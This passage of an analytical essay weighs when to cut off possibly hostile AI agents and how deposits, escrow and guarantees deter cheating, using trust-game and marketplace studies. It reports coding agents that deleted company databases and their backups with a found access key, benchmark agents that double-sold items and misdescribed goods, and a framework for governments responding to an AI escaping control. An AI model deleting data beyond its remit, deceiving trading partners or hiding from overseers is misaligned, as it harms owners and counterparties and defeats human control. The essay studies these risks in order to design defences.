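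An attacker may also target the means of recovery. In April 2026, Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that a Cursor coding agent had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026) describes what seems to be the same case, at a startup called PocketOS, in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' community site. According to Smith, the agent had found an access key in the code it was reading and deleted the backups as well. Neither account describes an attack, but a thief with the same key could have done this on purpose and would have had more reason to look for the backups.

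These limits can cancel most of a backup's benefit. The table again uses costs of 10 for cutting off a harmless agent, 1,000 for losing the database and 20 for restoring it.

| Situation | Cost of a missed threat | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 1,000 | 1% |
| Backup that works 99% of the time | 30 | 25% |
| The same backup, but the hostile agent also leaks a secret worth 200 | 230 | 4% |
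| Backup that the attacker manages to destroy in 60% of attacks | 608 | 1.6% |

A firm that measures its backup's reliability from past accidents would place itself in the second row of the table, but against a capable attacker it may belong in the last row. Accidents rarely damage a database and its backup together, whereas an attacker will try to damage both. An attacker can also corrupt records slowly, so that every saved snapshot contains the damage by the time anyone notices. The usual defences are to keep one copy that no agent's credentials can delete and to keep old snapshots for longer than an attacker is likely to wait.

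The threshold should also depend on the kind of action. On these figures, a firm that sees a 15% chance that an agent is a threat could let it keep editing records, as long as the agent can't reach the backups, but should already have cut off its access to secrets. Separate permissions for reading secrets and editing ordinary files make this possible.

Undoing an action can also go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. Anyone who can trigger a rollback can also use it to destroy honest work, so rollback needs as much protection as deletion.

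### When a countermeasure becomes cheap

Backups make an agent more patient because they reduce the harm an attacker can do. Reducing the harm done by the agent's own countermeasures has the opposite effect. Suppose a shutdown costs C whether or not the threat is real, and prevents damage D if it is. As with the animal that flees from a possible lion, F is then C and M is D − C, so the threshold is simply

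C/D.

If a missed threat causes a loss (D) of 1,000 and a shutdown causes a loss (C) of 100, a shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of a threat is above 10%. Cutting C to 20 lowers that threshold to 2%. A shutdown is then the right choice at a suspicion of 5%, because it loses 20 and prevents an expected loss of 50, but 19 in 20 such shutdowns will be false alarms.

Gruetzemacher applies similar reasoning to the loss of control over an advanced AI system, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The mildest of his three classes of response stays within a single data centre. The next restricts networks and computing power more widely, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could affect billions of people. He proposes that governments use each class only when the incident threatens damage of about the same order as the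 response would do. This matches C/D when the threat is certain, but if leaders are only 50% sure, the threatened damage should be at least twice the damage the response would do.

He therefore wants countries to prepare for the effects of their own emergency measures by securing supplies of food and medicine and adding spare power capacity. Leaders who know that people would still have food during a shutdown are more likely to order one when it is needed. These preparations also make the threat of a shutdown more believable, which might deter an AI system that was weighing its chances of escaping control.

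The argument for readier action is sound if leaders can judge p reasonably well, but Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, which matter more as the threshold for action falls. He recognizes the danger of false alarms for the most drastic measures, and generally reserves automatic "circuit breakers", like those that halt trading in a falling stock market, for milder measures that people can quickly reset. Deterrence is less certain. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks. A government known to act on slight suspicion gives such a system more reason to hide or to move first.

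Some preparations reduce both C and D. A spare power supply, for example, helps a hospital through both a deliberate shutdown and an attack on the grid. If it halves both C and D, the threshold doesn't change, but the country loses less whichever mistake it makes.

Among commercial agents, the side that decides on a suspension often doesn't pay most of its cost. Suppose a firm has a standby agent, so pausing a supplier's agent costs the firm only 1, and a pause would prevent damage of 100 if the supplier's agent were hostile. The firm will pause the agent once it sees a 1% chance that the agent is hostile. If each needless pause costs the supplier 20 and the firm had to count that loss as its own, its threshold would be about 18%.

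## Guarantees, deposits and contracts between agents that trade

Backups can't recover a stolen payment, so somebody else has to repay the money or make the thief return it. People who deal with strangers have long relied on insurers, courts and marketplaces for this, and economists have studied how both sides behave once they have this protection.

### Compensating the victim or rewarding honesty

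The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, with several colleagues, used the trust game to compare remedies. One player decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get a moderate payoff. If she does, the second player can reward her trust, leaving both better off, or betray it, earning more himself but leaving her worse off than if she hadn't trusted him.

Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser (2005), in *The Elasticity of Trust*, measured thresholds directly by asking students what share of partners would have to be trustworthy before they would trust one. Students who required more than the actual share got the safe payoff, and the rest got a payoff that depended on what their partner did. Not trusting paid 10, rewarded trust paid 15 and betrayed trust paid 8. The cost of a false alarm, F, was therefore 5 and the cost of a missed threat, M, was 2, so a player who cared only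 about money should have accepted up to a 71% chance of betrayal. On average, Swiss students accepted 49%, Americans 46%, Kuwaitis 39%, Omanis 28% and Emiratis 19%.

Part of the gap came from a dislike of being betrayed, rather than of losing money. Americans accepted a 68% chance of the bad outcome when a draw from an urn decided it. They lost little by being cautious, because only 28% to 43% of partners in the five countries rewarded trust, and at those rates trusting earned at most about one point more than playing safe.

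In the United States and Oman, the researchers also ran a version in which the victim of a betrayal received 6 instead of 8. This doubled M to 4, which by the formula should have lowered the threshold from 71% to 56%. The Americans' average threshold fell by almost exactly that much, from 46% to 31%, while the Omanis' average barely changed. The betrayer's payoff also rose by 2, so some Americans may have been reacting to the greater temptation to betray. Even so, the formula predicted the change in the Americans' threshold much better than it predicted their starting threshold.

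Compensation also affects the person who might betray. A later chapter by Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues (2012), also called *The Elasticity of Trust*, describes an experiment by Al-Ississ and Bohnet in Jordan and the United States. A betrayed player kept between 10% and 90% of what she would have had by playing safe. As this share rose from 10% to 90%, the proportion of partners who rewarded trust fell from 68% to 51%, although their own payoffs never changed. They may have minded less about cheating someone who would lose little. Americans trusted more as the compensation rose, but Jordanians did not. Given how their partners behaved, the Americans would have earned most with the least compensation.

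In *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game* (2017), Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues ran a trust game with 606 students in Oman, the United States and Vietnam. Playing safe paid both players 10 points, rewarded trust paid both 15, and betrayal paid the first player 5 and her partner 25. The first player could add 5 points to one of these payoffs. She could insure herself by raising her payoff after a betrayal to 10, or offer her partner a bonus for rewarding her trust. Of those who chose one or the other, 68% took the insurance.

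Partners rewarded trust only 14% of the time after a player had insured herself, compared with 46% after she had offered a bonus. Trusting with insurance still earned more, an average of 10.7 points compared with 9.6 for trusting with a bonus, and the bonus average was lower than the payoff from playing safe. An honest partner who got the bonus received 20 points but could have had 25 by cheating.

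When the researchers assigned the remedy at random, partners rewarded trust 26% of the time under insurance and 48% of the time under a bonus. The bonus worked about as well as when someone had chosen to offer it, so the money probably mattered more than the gesture. No group played without either remedy, so the experiment can't show how much dishonesty the insurance itself caused.

Letting victims punish did not clearly help. In the experiments described in the 2012 chapter, run in Saudi Arabia and the United States, a betrayed player could pay 2 or 4 points to take 10 from her betrayer. Betrayal earned 7 points more than honesty, so a purely selfish partner would have stopped cheating once the chance of a fine passed 70%. Partners put that chance at about 50%, apparently aware that victims often won't pay to punish, and the threat had no significant effect on how many of them rewarded trust.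 American victims punished 50% of betrayals when it cost them 2 points and 29% when it cost 4. For Saudis the figures were 100% and 6%, though from very small samples.

### Who pays when a seller cheats

Marketplaces protect buyers in several ways that look similar to the buyer. Under a guarantee, a third party such as the marketplace or an insurer refunds the buyer. Under escrow, a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. With a deposit, the seller puts up money in advance and forfeits it if he cheats.

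Suppose an agent can buy a machine part for 100. The part is worth 120 to the buyer and costs the seller 80 to supply. The buyer loses 20 by refusing an honest seller (F) and 100 by paying a cheat who sends nothing (M). Suppose also that the judge of disputes can establish the truth in 70% of cases of cheating and never blames an honest seller. The seller puts down a deposit of 150. If cheating is established, the buyer gets its 100 back from the deposit and the marketplace keeps the other 50.

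| Protection | Cost to the buyer of a missed threat | Buyer's threshold | Seller's expected profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 17% | 100 |
| Guarantee | 30 | 40% | 100 |
| Escrow | 30 | 40% | 30 |
| Deposit of 150 | 30 | 40% | −5 |

An honest seller earns 20 in every row. The three protections make the buyer equally trusting, but only the deposit makes cheating less profitable than honesty. Escrow would too if the judge could determine the truth in more than 80% of cases. Under the guarantee, the seller has as much reason to cheat as he had with no protection, and he has more willing customers.

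A larger deposit can make up for a judge that misses many cheats, because the deterrent is the deposit multiplied by the seller's chance of losing it. To deter cheating here, the deposit has to exceed 80 divided by that chance, which is about 114 if the judge catches 70% of cheats and 400 if it catches 20%. But a larger deposit also makes the judge's mistakes more expensive for honest sellers. If the judge wrongly blames them in 2% of sales, a deposit of 150 costs them an average of 3 per sale and a deposit of 400 costs them 8, out of a profit of 20.

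Buyers can also cheat, by denying that a parcel arrived to reclaim the money from escrow, or by provoking a dispute to collect the seller's deposit. In the example, the buyer never receives more than the price she paid, which limits how much she can gain from a false claim. A marketplace can also require a deposit from the buyer, which she loses if her complaint proves false.

### Moral hazard and its remedies

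People may take less care, or behave worse, when someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and a guarantee can cause it in both buyers and sellers. Suppose the buyer in the example can run a check on each seller that costs 5 and exposes half of all cheats. Without protection, the check is worth its cost if more than 10% of sellers cheat, but the guarantee raises that threshold to 33%.

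The guarantor's payouts can then grow quickly. In the limiting case, where cheats keep arriving until buyers reach their threshold, 40% of sellers cheat and the guarantor pays out an average of 28 per sale, which is more than a buyer gains from an honest sale.

*Reputation and Regulations* (2016), by Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, examines what happened when eBay added a buyer guarantee to its existing system of badges for reputable sellers. Sellers with a badge had been able to charge more, and this premium shrank, as one would expect if buyers had less to fear from sellers without badges. Sellers' service improved, and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. The study estimates that the guarantee raised total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, by 2.9%.

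eBay can recover a refund from a seller who was at fault. If it does so every time in the example, a cheat's expected profit falls from 100 to 30, the same as under escrow. If eBay paid every refund itself, the guarantee would give sellers no reason to improve.

Cai and Jin found a less favorable result in the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, where stronger buyer protection was associated with worse evaluations of sellers and slower market growth. In their model, protection makes buyers more willing to trust, which attracts dishonest sellers and can encourage those already there to cheat more. They conclude that protecting buyers may not work unless sellers also have a stronger reason to behave well. The two studies are consistent if what matters most is who ultimately pays for refunds, though eBay and Eachnet differed in many other ways.

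Insurers usually address this problem by making the buyer bear part of the loss. If the guarantee refunded only 80% of the price, M would be 44 and checking sellers would be worth the cost once 23% of them cheated. This makes buyers more careful but does not change the seller's profit from cheating. To reduce that profit, the guarantor has to recover the money from the seller, charge higher fees to sellers with bad records, or exclude them.

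Better information about sellers helps too. In May 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative feedback, which some had used to retaliate against buyers who complained. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after the change. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that more transparent ratings worked mainly by reducing moral hazard, meaning that existing sellers behaved better.

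### What agent payment systems protect against

The first payment systems for AI agents were designed mainly to prove that someone had authorized a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are records the user signs cryptographically. One kind sets out what the agent may buy and within what limits, and another approves an exact basket at an exact price. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the same month, gives a shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and until a set time.

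Both protocols limit how much a faulty or hijacked buying agent can spend. The mandates also give a judge evidence of who agreed to what. But neither protocol originally required sellers to post a deposit. A buyer who paid by card and received nothing had to rely on the seller's refund policy or a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment and the seller usually bears the loss.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, launched a different system called x402 in May 2025. It lets an agent pay for data or a service with a stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency such as the dollar. Once the blockchain has recorded a payment, nobody can reverse it. That hardly matters when an agent pays a cent for an answer, because it loses almost nothing if the answer is bad and can then stop buying. For a purchase of $1,000, the buyer would also need escrow or a deposit.

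Agents that trade with only ratings to restrain them cheat. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents bought and sold items, haggled, and rated one another for 30 days. They then put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and under ordinary instructions all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Adding sales targets and deadlines made every model do so more often.

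Instructions to exploit other traders raised the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through even though goods were missing or their condition was overstated from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4, the share reached 55.5%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling items the agents had never held. An expected penalty of more than $13 per agent per week would have more than offset this gain.

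Some of the failures would also have weakened escrow. Agents sometimes tried to confirm a purchase before its delivery date, or before a planned meeting without having inspected the goods. If the buyer's confirmation releases the money, an agent that confirms too early gives up its owner's protection. Releasing the money on a carrier's delivery record is safer, though a seller can still send an empty box.

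### Contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models. They had six models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to maximize its own points.

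The researchers added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's recent record. In the mediator version, players could hand their decision to a program that acted according to how many others had done the same. In the contract version, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

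The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows payoffs after simulated selection, in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | Not measured |
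| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Contracts probably did best because they leave the least to guess. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the victim gets 0. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the victim 2, the defector gets 1 and the victim gets 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If a third party paid the victim instead, a player could still gain by cheating a partner who was certain to cooperate. Reducing the loss from being cheated (ℓ) made people cooperate more in the laboratory games, but a contract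 also removes the gain from cheating.

Reputation did badly partly because the models did not reward good records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Information about earlier partners made the results worse, although in theory it helps players tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat.

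In a trust game, most models' proposed contracts made cooperation a stable outcome only 50% to 67% of the time. But a group needs only one good proposal if its members can recognize it, and usually at least one won everyone's approval. GPT-4o, the oldest model, did worst under contracts, recovering 45% of the possible gain. Claude recovered only 56%, apparently because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

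These contracts had advantages that real ones lack. The game recorded every action correctly and transferred the payments automatically, so no player could lie about what it had done, refuse to pay or disappear. The results after selection also depend on the assumption that users switch to whichever model earns most. Overall, the results support using contracts where software can check performance and collect the money, but they are much weaker evidence for contracts that depend on a court.

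Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. Each seller chose the real quality of its goods, the quality it advertised and whether to back the claim with a deposit (a "warrant"). Buyers learned the real quality after paying. If a claim backed by a deposit was false, the buyer could challenge it and receive the deposit, minus a fixed fee.

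A seller who lies saves the difference in cost between good and bad products, but loses the deposit if the buyer challenges. If lying saves 4 and the deposit is 10, lying is profitable only when buyers challenge less than 40% of false claims. Buyers in this market gain by challenging if the deposit exceeds the fee, whereas victims in the trust game had to spend their own points on revenge. With ratings alone, sellers exploited the system by misdescribing their goods. Deposits reduced the deception, and welfare stayed higher even when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. The effect may be a different size in other markets, because this one could verify every challenged claim perfectly and the study used only one model, which is now old.

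### What a penalty requires

In these experiments, someone could always tell which player had cheated and take something from it. Outside the laboratory, whoever runs the marketplace must first identify whom to charge. An AI agent may have no money of its own, and nobody knows whether losing money would matter to it. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that people can copy, branch and retrain agents, so an agent may have several continuations or none. If it does not care about the reputation of its continuations, repeated dealings will do less to keep it honest.

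Penalizing the owner is therefore more dependable, because the owner does care about money and can change the agent's instructions or replace its model. The BazaarBench results support this, since much of the cheating came from instructions that an owner might give. An owner who also has to pay for accidental cheating has a reason to test the agent before letting it trade.

A single deposit for a whole account can fail to deter cheating when the owner runs many copies of an agent. Suppose an owner posts 150 once and then runs 20 copies of a selling agent, each of which cheats a different buyer on the same afternoon. Cheating earns 80 more than an honest sale, so the owner gains an extra 1,600 before the judge settles the first complaint, and can lose only the 150 deposit. The marketplace can prevent this by requiring a deposit for every open sale, or by limiting how many sales an account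 can have open at once.

Throwaway identities cause similar trouble for ratings. A seller with a bad record can open a new account, and a seller who plans to leave has little reason to protect a good record. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback shortly before they left the site. If a new account costs 1 and cheating earns an extra 80, the threat of a bad rating won't deter a seller who can start again as a trusted one. Marketplaces can treat newcomers with suspicion, but this also keeps out honest ones. A deposit that the newcomer gets back after a period of honest trading lets the marketplace trust it without knowing its history. Verifying the owner's legal identity gives more protection, because victims can also sue for losses larger than the deposit.

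When agents dispute a deposit, the judge matters as much as the money. Software can check whether a file arrived or a payment went through, but it is harder to decide whether a report was careless or a buyer's instructions were too vague to follow. If an AI model judges the dispute, the parties may write their evidence to manipulate it, as attackers can with agent cards. A marketplace can let software settle small, clear cases and send the rest to people, who need a record that neither side can alter.

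Some harms exceed any penalty the owner could pay. Suppose an owner saves 500 by skipping a safety test, and this creates a 1% chance of doing 100,000 worth of damage. The expected damage is 1,000, so the test is worth running. But an owner with only 20,000 in assets faces an expected penalty of 200 and does better to skip it. If insurance were compulsory, the insurer would have to pay the victims and would therefore have a reason to demand the test. If the harm could bankrupt the insurer as well, or if money can't make up for it, the marketplace has to prevent the action.

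### Leaving punishment to somebody else

A deposit penalizes an attacker even if it strikes first. The attacker hands over the money before the attack and can't recover it by disabling the victim's agent, so that agent doesn't need the power to retaliate.

Outside penalties also separate the decision to punish from the victim's fear or anger. The change to eBay's feedback rules suggests that a market can improve when one side can no longer retaliate. Sellers had been retaliating against buyers who told the truth, which made the ratings less useful to everyone else. An AI agent that can punish its critics could silence complaints in the same way.

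Deposits and contracts protect a firm only if somebody can impose the penalty. A thief who breaks in with a stolen password has signed no contract and posted no deposit, and may live where no court will pursue him. A marketplace can do little to an attacker that doesn't trade there. It may also be unwilling to act against its largest seller, or may own the agent that cheated. In such cases the firm needs backups and restricted permissions to limit its losses, and should refuse to deal on weaker evidence of a threat than it would otherwise require.

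Outside penalties can also come too late. If a court takes a year to award damages, a small supplier may go bankrupt before the money arrives, even if the award would have covered its loss. For that supplier, M depends on how much it can recover before its own bills fall due. A guarantor can help by paying the supplier at once and then pursuing the cheat for the money.
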